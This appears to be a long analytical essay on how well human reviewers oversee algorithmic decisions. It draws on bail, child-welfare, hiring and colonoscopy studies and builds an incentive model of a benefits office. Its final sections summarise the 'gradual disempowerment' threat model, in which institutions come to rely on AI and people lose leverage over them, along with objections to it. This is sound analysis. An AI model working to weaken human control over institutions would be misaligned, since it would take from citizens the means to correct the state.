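Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the defendants of lenient judges. These judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those cases to full release. This is reasonable because the court's rota assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random.

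One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

The good judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. These judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues attribute their success to information the algorithm did not use, such as notes from a pretrial officer. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to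 recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been released and then arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in accuracy.

The court could not easily limit overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the top 10%. A benefits office would face the same problem with reviewers who handle a few hundred disputed claims each.

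These judges also usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The study is good evidence about hurried review of a file, but it cannot show how the same people would do with an hour and a chance to ask questions. Its method also depends on the law giving bail judges a single measurable aim. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of misconduct, but the method would not work for decisions that legitimately balance several aims, such as sentencing.

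### The Dane County trial

A tool that predicts well may not improve decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they see its output. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed the third question directly.

The court used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, under which the defendant pays nothing. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the official setting bail saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of the cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that in all cases the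 official had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, which the tool did not use.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. It counted a decision as wrong if the official demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or offended. No one can observe the first kind of error in a single case, but the trial's design allows a comparison between its two groups. Both should contain about the same number of people who would miss court or offend on a signature bond. If officials who see the score release ten fewer of those people on signature bonds, they must have demanded cash bail from ten more. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in each.

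Officials' decisions agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time when they did not see it and 75.5% of the time when they did, but their error rate did not change significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also did not find that officials were good at choosing which recommendations to override. Both results fit the study of the mid-Atlantic judges. But following the recommendations alone would probably have led to worse decisions than the officials made, mainly because more people would have been given cash bail when they did not need it.

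Part of this difference comes from how the two studies make the comparison. In cases that officials decided without the tool, they imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time, while the tool recommended it 36.5% of the time. A harsher decision-maker will demand bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate constant. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them, which is what an office would get if it let its software decide.

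Whether the trial favours the officials over the tool also depends on how much each error matters. When the outcome was missing court, the data favoured the officials if an unnecessary demand for bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly lenient decision. For violent offences, the threshold was 0.35. Someone who thinks a missed violent offence is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail is using a ratio of 0.1, at which the trial gives no clear support for the officials. These results used interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

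*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which reports the trial's final results, found that officials responded to the tool's scores but found no clear improvement in outcomes. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. Among all defendants, 28% were involved in new criminal activity when the official saw the score and 27% when the official did not, a difference that is probably due to chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

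Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail also seems to have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect review of the recommendations could hardly have affected crime. Better review of benefits claims could have a larger effect, because a wrongful refusal costs the claimant money whatever happens later.

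*Man and machine* similarly concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions in American courts generally. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, in which researchers recorded all the information available to the judges. Such a record can help show whether a judge who departs from a score is responding to something in the file.

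### Hotline staff and miscalculated scores

More encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear the caller's account and can look up hundreds of pieces of data about the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the county introduced a tool that condenses those data into a single risk score. The county's guidelines strongly encouraged staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

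A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which accidentally tested how reviewers respond to bad advice. When a low score appeared beside a worrying call, staff drew on their experience and outside information and sent some of these cases for investigation anyway. Chouldechova (2022) used the same kind of fault to study whether staff overrode the tool more often when it had misestimated the risk. Staff had not simply ignored the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its assessments overall after it was introduced.

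This finding comes from a real office where mistakes had serious consequences, so it is more relevant to public agencies than findings from a flight simulator. But the fault affected only the score, and staff still had the caller's account. If the caller had lied, or if the county's records had been wrong, the staff and the tool could have made the same mistake. The finding also covers only miscalculated scores. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and the finding does not show that staff would recognise when it is.

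### Why some reviewers do better

The hotline staff and the best bail judges had information that the software lacked. Similarly, in an experiment that Angelova and colleagues summarise, algorithmic predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs can correct its arithmetic or reweigh the facts, but simple formulas are usually good at weighing a few facts consistently. Reviewers can add more when they have another source of information, such as a telephone call to the hotel.

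Reviewers with extra information can still make bad decisions. The weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones but gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. The students in Skitka's experiment had perfectly accurate gauges but often did not look at them. An office therefore has to check whether its reviewers have relevant independent information and whether they use it.

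Experience did not distinguish good judges from bad ones, and Angelova and colleagues cite other professionals who override badly. Hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation ended up with worse employees. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, chose no better than at random. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

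One possible reason is that people learn little from experience without feedback. A bail judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but never learns that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Similarly, when a claimant does not appeal a wrongful refusal, the benefits reviewer has no reason to count it as a mistake. Over time, the reviewer could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

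Some errors are also much easier to recognise than others. A reviewer can see whether a gauge is in the red zone and can check a payroll record to find out whether the cleaner worked in May. But no document can show whether a defendant will miss court in three months. If a tool gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing court and the defendant appears, the prediction may still have been right. The reviewer at the benefits office faces both kinds of question. Checking income is closer to reading a gauge, while deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the office is closer to predicting behaviour. A single figure, such as the office's 60% recognition rate, would hide this difference.

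### Explanations, warnings and a second reviewer

A common proposal is to show reviewers why the software reached its result and how uncertain that result is. Gaube and colleagues write that explanations and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight".

The bail studies give some reason for that caution. The mid-Atlantic judges saw a list of every risk factor the tool had used, had been trained in the scoring system, and could recalculate a more detailed score. Few explanations of an algorithm could be more complete, yet 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. A full and accurate explanation is therefore not enough to ensure that overrides improve on the tool's recommendations. Because every judge received this information, the study cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

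Risk scores and confidence levels can also mislead reviewers. In Dane County, the rates at which people missed court differed only modestly between those scored 1 and those scored 6, so a reviewer who took the scale at face value would have overestimated the difference in risk. Before a benefits office displays "94% confident" beside a recommendation, it should check whether about 94% of such recommendations are right.

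Skitka tested several simpler remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, using the same flight task. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Some saw the word "verify" beside every prompt, and some were told in training that they must check each one. None of these remedies significantly changed how many events the students missed or how many false prompts they followed.

Teaching the students about automation bias worked better. Those who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events. This partly supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may make people check a doubtful recommendation, but it doesn't help them know where to look when the software has flagged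 nothing. The students did the task shortly after their training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months.

### Reviewing language models

These experiments all used older tools that produced a prompt, a score or a simple recommendation, so none tested how well officials review a language model's written reasons. Ben-Michael and colleagues did examine a language model in Dane County, and found that replacing the official with it would have made decisions less accurate. But their paper dates from October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. They also tested the model as a replacement for the official, not how well officials would have corrected its mistakes.

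Reviewers could catch more or fewer errors in generated text than in scores. Written reasons give them specific statements to check. A reviewer who reads in a draft that the hotel cleaner has two jobs can look for two employers in the tax record, whereas a score of 0.4 contains no specific claim to check. But a well-written draft may lead the reviewer to believe that someone has already checked it.

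Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors may depend on what else they read. Language models can both summarise a file and recommend a decision, and a busy office will be tempted to use them for both. If the summary leaves out the cleaner's note about two months without shifts, a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. That reviewer would lack the independent information that allowed the hotline staff in Allegheny County to question a score.

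## Why does careful review decline over time?

Most studies of reviewers' accuracy measure it at one moment, but an office relies on its reviewers for years. In that time, the number of claims may multiply and the software usually improves. Both changes make reviewers less likely to read carefully, even if they are as able as before.

### Twenty-three seconds per claim

The benefits office has four reviewers, who work a combined 6,400 hours a year. If the office receives 100,000 claims a year, they have 3.8 minutes per claim. If it takes over the claims of neighbouring regions and receives a million a year, the time per claim falls to 23 seconds. The software can process the additional claims at little extra cost, so decisions will go out on time even if the office hires nobody.

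Suppose a proper check, including a look at the payroll record, takes 10 minutes. The four reviewers can make 38,400 such checks a year. If they choose claims at random, they will catch about 1,150 errors however many claims there are. About 3,850 errors will remain if there are 100,000 claims, and nearly 49,000 if there are a million. Without anyone deciding to weaken the review, the reviewers could instead start opening every file and approving most of them after a glance. They would catch fewer errors, but the office could report that a person had reviewed every claim.

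More staff would solve the problem of time, but reviewers who have enough time may still stop checking.

### When a check no longer pays

Suppose the office has 100,000 claims and hires enough reviewers, about eleven, to spend 10 minutes on each. A reviewer who weighs only the personal costs and benefits will check a claim if

error rate × chance of recognising an error × value of catching it > cost of checking.

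For a reviewer, the value of catching an error includes credit from a supervisor, avoiding later trouble and the satisfaction of having helped someone. Suppose the reviewer would give up 200 minutes for these benefits. With a 60% chance of recognising an error, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the software is wrong in more than 8.3% of claims, since 8.3% × 60% × 200 minutes is about 10 minutes, the time a check takes. The public has more at stake, because a wrong refusal may cost a family its rent. If catching an error is worth 2,000 minutes to the public, checking remains worthwhile for the public until the error rate falls to 0.83%.

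Between those two rates, a check is worthwhile for the public but not for the reviewer, who does all the work and receives a tenth of the benefit. The table shows the result for 100,000 claims, again assuming that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation.

| Software's error rate | Reviewer's expected gain from a 10-minute check | Public's expected gain | Errors left if reviewers check every claim | Errors left if they check only when it pays them |
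|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 120 minutes | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1.2 minutes | 12 minutes | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 200 | 500 |

When the office replaces software that is wrong in 10% of claims with software that is wrong in 5%, the reviewers stop checking, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 4,000 to 5,000. Without their checks, the new software leaves claimants better off only if it is wrong in fewer than 4% of claims.

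Review can also lapse without an upgrade. A new reviewer does not know the error rate and may begin by checking everything. After 100 checks at an error rate of 5%, the reviewer has spent 1,000 minutes and caught three errors, or 333 minutes per error caught. After a few months of this, most people will learn that checking seldom finds an error. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on such learning. People relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and when those systems later gave wrong guidance, they missed even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

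All the values in this model are invented, and few reviewers calculate this way. A reviewer who cares about each claimant as much as the public does would keep checking down to 0.83%. The model therefore predicts a decline only where the reviewer's stake is smaller than the public's, which is likely when reviewers never meet the claimants and their manager counts completed files.

### The errors that remain

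So far the chance of recognising an error has stayed at 60%, but an upgrade may change it, because developers tend to fix the mistakes that people notice and report. Suppose that 3,000 of the office's 5,000 errors are easy to spot, such as one employer counted twice, and reviewers recognise 90% of them. The other 2,000 are hard to spot, such as a misjudged medical condition, and reviewers recognise 15%. In total, reviewers recognise 3,000 of the 5,000 errors, or 60%.

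An upgrade removes 2,500 of the easy errors. Reviewers who examined every claim would now recognise 450 of the remaining 500 easy errors and 300 of the 2,000 hard ones, or 30% of all remaining errors. They are as skilled as before, but the reviewer's expected gain from a check has fallen from 6 minutes to 1.5. If a further upgrade removes the last easy errors, the public's expected gain also falls, to 6 minutes, and a 10-minute check is no longer worthwhile for anyone, although 2,000 people a year still receive a wrong decision.

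### Two models of authority and learning

Economists have studied the same conflict with more general models. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who must choose between projects without knowing which is good. A worker can try to find out, and must work harder for a higher chance of success. An AI finds out with a fixed probability, *E*, at no cost. The worker and the employer may prefer different projects, but each gains something from the other's favourite. The employer first gives either the worker or the AI the final say. The worker, who knows how good the AI is, then chooses how hard to work.

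The worker makes less effort if the AI has the final say, because the worker's findings then matter only when the AI has failed. Under either arrangement, effort falls as the AI improves. In the simplest version, the worker's chance of finding out is 1 − *E* if the AI decides and 1 − *βE* if the worker decides, where *β* is the worker's gain from the employer's preferred option as a share of the gain from the worker's own. If *β* is one half and *E* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the worker's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.1 if the AI decides, but only from 0.7 to 0.55 if the worker does. A benefits office that lets the software's recommendation take effect at midnight may therefore weaken its reviewers' effort, even if the software and their workload stay the same.

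A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose the employer and the worker want the same project, and the worker would always find it without AI. If the employer gives the final say to an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker's chance of finding the project drops to one half, and the worker and the AI together find it only 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues show that an employer may therefore do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be. The employer may even choose one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to find an alternative.

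The model predicts that effort will fall with each upgrade, but because it covers a single decision, it doesn't account for reviewers who tire of the same software. It also assumes that the worker knows how good the AI is.

De Véricourt and Gurkan drop that last assumption in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. They model a supervisor who repeatedly makes the same kind of high-stakes decision with a machine's advice and concentrates on getting each case right. She revises her opinion of the machine as she sees how its advice turns out, which happens only when she acts. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy learns whether the patient had cancer, but if she decides against it she may never find out, and so she learns nothing about the machine from that case.

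Under some conditions, the supervisor never decides whether the machine is better, however many cases she sees. She regularly overrules it without ever ignoring it. Under other conditions, she may come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. According to an earlier abstract that Bilkent University published for a seminar, she may also wrongly conclude that it is worse. These are mathematical results, and neither author tested them on real supervisors.

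They do not predict that review always declines, since an undecided supervisor keeps overruling, but they suggest why a lapse might last. Suppose the benefits software recommends which claims to investigate for undeclared income, and the reviewers have stopped questioning it. If a change in the tax data raises the software's error rate from 5% to 9%, checking would be worthwhile again, but reviewers who no longer check are unlikely to notice the increase.

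### Recruiters with good and bad software

In the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and choose candidates for interview on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The other groups received AI recommendations that were right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases, and he told each group how accurate its recommendations were. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, on average about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

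The recruiters learned whether they had been right after each of the first 12 applications, and the analysis covers the remaining 32. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on an application, those with the 85% tool about 19 seconds, and those with the 75% tool about 30. Recruiters with the 85% tool also followed it more often, in 74% of cases compared with 53% for those with the 75% tool.

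The effect on accuracy is less clear. Recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases without AI, in 74.4% with the better tool and in 75.4% with the worse one. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. When Dell'Acqua also counted how confident recruiters were in each answer, the group with the worse tool did better, with borderline statistical significance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that better software reduces effort than that it makes decisions worse.

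Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more serious objection, that the recruiters relied on the better tool too little. It would have been right in 85% of cases by itself, and they lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even the recruiters with the nearly perfect tool were right in only about 85% of cases, because they kept overruling it. The theory behind the experiment assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which was untrue of these recruiters, who scored 72.3% by themselves. An employer who bought worse software to keep them alert would have gained little. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better tool more favorably, so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did.

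The experiment lasted about an hour, too short to show a decline over months. Accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications. The group with the 75% tool initially spent about 12 seconds longer on each application than the group without AI, but the difference fell to 8 seconds in the second half.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who stops checking for long enough may lose the ability to check. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants and other automated processes. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skill only by running the plant, which the machine now does for them. Failures also usually happen in abnormal situations, which need more skill than routine work did. Bainbridge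 concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to step in.

Her argument applies to the benefits office if its reviewers learned to judge claims by deciding them. Someone who joined after the software arrived has never had to work out from a blank form whether a claimant was homeless. A reviewer who checks 40 files a day sees about two errors a day at an error rate of 5%, but only about one a week at 0.5%.

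Some of the first measurements from practice come from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed the examinations, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

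Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, they found one in 25.3%, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors working without it in those trials might already have come to depend on it.

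The study cannot establish that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. They adjusted for age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had initially been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the growths that matter most for cancer.

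Three months is also a short time to lose a skill the doctors had practised for an average of 27 years. They may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was not marking the screen. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought over-reliance might partly explain it. Doctors who had lost skill would need training, while those who were paying less attention would need a reason to look carefully.

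In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on their work, the doctors did not get worse at examinations without the software. Those who initially found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. But the study covered only one centre, and the research team included developers of the software. Doctors in both studies continued to do some examinations unaided, so regular practice alone cannot explain why one group declined and the other did not. Together, the studies show that loss of skill is a real possibility but not inevitable.

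### Who takes the blame

The value a reviewer places on catching an error also depends on what happens to people who miss one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system over which they had little control fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One example is the Detroit investigators whom the police chief blamed for a false facial recognition match.

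Blaming reviewers for missed errors can make them more careful only if more careful checking would have caught those errors. A reviewer with 23 seconds per claim will miss errors however hard they try, and may reasonably treat the occasional reprimand as bad luck. A director who can blame the reviewer also has less reason to pay for more review time.

Reviewers also have personal reasons to avoid overriding the software. Suppose each override takes 80 minutes in the office with the four-page form and the supervisor's signature. Catching an error was worth 200 minutes to the reviewer and is now worth 120, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 14%, rather than 8.3%. The benefit is even smaller if colleagues treat an override as a sign of poor judgement. Agreeing is safer because the reviewer, like the bail judges, can partly blame the software for a mistake. Spatola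 argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make reliance on the software rational for the individual.

### What might reverse the decline

If this account is right, an office could restore checking by making it more worthwhile to catch errors or by making checks take less effort. Athey has drawn a similar conclusion from her model. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes her as saying that organisations must change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

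At an error rate of 5%, catching an error has to be worth at least 333 minutes to the reviewer, so the office would have to add a bonus of about two and a quarter hours' pay. At 1%, the bonus would have to be about three days' pay. Even that bonus would be less than the public's loss from an error, but the office would have to determine which overrides were right before paying it. If the office paid for every override, reviewers would soon overturn correct recommendations. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive, but he could not test this because he offered all his recruiters the same bonus.

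Making checks quicker avoids that problem. If showing the tax record next to the claimant's own account cut a check from 10 minutes to 5, checking would be worthwhile at an error rate of 5%, even without a bonus. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they are easier to follow than the task itself and when users have a real incentive to examine the output. That fits the model, but the finding is about explanations and does not show that workers who had stopped checking started again.

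Feedback could help reviewers who no longer know how often the software is wrong. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* quotes Gurkan as recommending that people learn from a machine constantly, "not just selectively". The office could fully investigate a random sample of claims, including those nobody had questioned, and tell reviewers the results. This would correct a reviewer who wrongly believed the software was nearly perfect. But if reviewers learned that the error rate was 1%, they would have good reason to check less.

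Workload is the easiest of these to change. Extra hours give reviewers time for checks but don't make the checks worth their effort, so the office would also have to choose which claims people read. In the earlier example, it sent reviewers 10,000 claims that contained 2,000 errors. A check in that queue has an expected value of 24 minutes to the reviewer, well above the time it takes, and the four reviewers could read the whole queue in about 1,700 hours. However, nobody looks at the other 3,000 errors. If the office had a million claims and the queue grew in proportion, reading it would take about 16,700 hours, and the reviewers would again have too little time.

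None of the studies described here tested whether changing pay, feedback or workload would get reviewers who had stopped checking to start again. The closest result is that recruiters spent longer on applications when their software was worse, but few offices would choose worse software as a remedy. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials in colonoscopy, in which the same doctors would work under different conditions in turn. A benefits office could run a similar trial by giving half its reviewers more time for each claim or a bonus for each confirmed error they catch, switching the two groups after six months, and comparing how many known errors each group found.

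## What pushes institutions towards machines, and what pulls them back?

Bonuses, quicker checks and extra reviewers might all restore careful reading, but someone has to pay for them. In the benefits office, that is the director, who answers to a minister for the budget and waiting times, and to the courts for the decisions. Pressure from the minister and the courts therefore helps determine whether anyone reads the files.

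### Cost, backlogs and rivals

Suppose deciding a claim by hand takes 45 minutes. The benefits office would need 75,000 hours a year, or 47 caseworkers, who would cost €2.35 million at €50,000 each. With software, it would pay €500,000 for a licence and €200,000 for its four reviewers. The saving of €1.65 million appears in this year's accounts, whereas a wrong refusal costs the office nothing unless the claimant appeals. A backlog adds to the pressure to use software, because the director can clear it by changing a setting, while new caseworkers need months of training.

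Rivalry between states may also push institutions towards machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states which rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation will fall behind states that give more power to AI. They add that governments may like software they can control because it does not take bribes, build a following or challenge orders out of conviction.

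This pressure varies between institutions. Claimants cannot take their claims to a competing benefits office, so a slow office can stay slow for years, while an army has to keep up with its enemies. Regulators fall in between, because the firms they supervise file documents and trade by machine, and an official who examines each filing by hand may find a breach long after the money has moved.

### Machine-written claims and replies

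The public can also put pressure on an office by using AI to write to it. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched for services where AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They identified 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Some German social courts, for instance, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. The method cannot prove that AI caused any of these surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed.

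When requests become both more numerous and longer, the two increases multiply. Suppose 5,000 of the benefits office's claimants appeal each year, in letters that take ten minutes each to read, or about 830 hours in total. If chatbots triple both the number of letters and the time each takes to read, the office needs 7,500 hours, more than its four reviewers work in a year. It could buy software to draft the replies, but a claimant with a chatbot can answer a reply in a minute, so more letters would arrive and the office would need the software even more.

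In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call this an arms race. They write that Brazil's courts began using AI to triage cases and then faced a growing number of cases filed with AI help. They expect any advantage to be temporary. Neither side can easily stop alone, because an office that goes back to reading by hand builds up a backlog, and a claimant who stops using a chatbot may write a weaker appeal than everyone else's.

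Institutions can respond in other ways, however. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in 2023 when AI-written stories overwhelmed it, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*. A benefits office cannot stop accepting applications, but it can make applying harder. Of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools in 21, added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

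Automation was the most common of these responses, but it occurred in only a quarter of the cases, and most of the tools handled a single step. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They think governments may add obstacles such as fees first, because a fee is quicker to introduce than a new system. A fee can keep humans reading the claims, but it does so by deterring some of the people who most need the service. Many of the extra claims may also be valid, made by people who previously found the forms too difficult.

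### When only the supplier can run the office

If the director chooses the software and lets the caseworkers go, the agency's decisions will depend on that software. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson warns that once AI is central to decisions, outages, sudden changes to a model or a vendor's bargaining power can alter them.

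The supplier's bargaining power comes from the cost of going back. While the office still has its 47 caseworkers, it would refuse a licence fee above €2.15 million, because at that price the software and its four reviewers cost as much as the caseworkers. Once the caseworkers have left, going back would require the office to train replacements for a year and pay for both arrangements in the meantime. A director who plans three years ahead would then accept a fee of up to about €3.3 million rather than return to human decisions.

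This is one way machine governance could be stable, like the marble in the bowl. A small disturbance, such as a price rise or a bad year of errors, does not bring back the old arrangement. An office could weaken the effect by keeping perhaps ten caseworkers who decide claims from scratch and can train others, but they would cost €500,000 a year and look like a waste whenever the software was working.

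### The state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument much further. In what they call gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI's abilities or any plot by AI systems to seize power.

They argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests both deliberately, as when citizens vote or complain, and as a by-product of institutions depending on them. A state needs people to do its work, pay its taxes, serve in its army and mostly obey its laws without being forced to. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they hold that this need drove states to become more responsive, for example by extending schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and police officers can refuse an order. The same dependence lets an official apply a harsh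 rule with some judgement.

AI could weaken each of these links. If machines do most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to educate people or keep them content. If machines do surveillance and policing, the state depends less on officers who might disobey. If machines draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to follow it without a machine's help. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

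The main historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by something like oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such states tend to be more independent of their people. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia has given its citizens generous public services but very little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. A state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still treat them well, but they have less power to insist on it, and much seems to depend on the institutions they had before the revenue arrived.

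### Why the loss might be permanent

People have reversed bad government before, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could not do it again once institutions relied on machines instead of people, mainly because they would lose the means of forcing a change. A strike has no force if machines do the work, and a mass refusal to pay tax does little to a state that gets its revenue from AI profits. Police might also use software to predict unrest and stop it before it grew.

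They also expect that attempts to fix the problem will move it elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The economy would then serve people again, but people would rely on the state for their living just as it stopped depending on them. A country that restricted AI to avoid these problems might fall behind countries that did not.

The claim that people will be permanently disempowered needs more support than the claim that states will delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show separately how those would disappear. Rebuilding the benefits office's staff, for example, is expensive, but a government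 that wanted to could do it in a year or two.

### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may lose their reason to care about ordinary citizens. But he doubts that everyone would lose power, because if AI systems do what their owners want, the heads of governments and AI companies would stay in charge and hold extreme power. These leaders would be few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control. He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-designed AI might be good, since people often decide badly.

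Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that formal power does not always remain real power. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they do it or where the money goes. Government AI would probably serve the institution rather than whoever heads it, in which case the head would just rubber-stamp decisions. If it served a president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. Another participant objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered him. Davidson asks why a leader who saw control slipping would not change the AI's goals.

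Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether a small elite would keep control. For someone applying for benefits, this dispute matters less than it seems, because the hotel cleaner would have little influence over the office that refused her either way.

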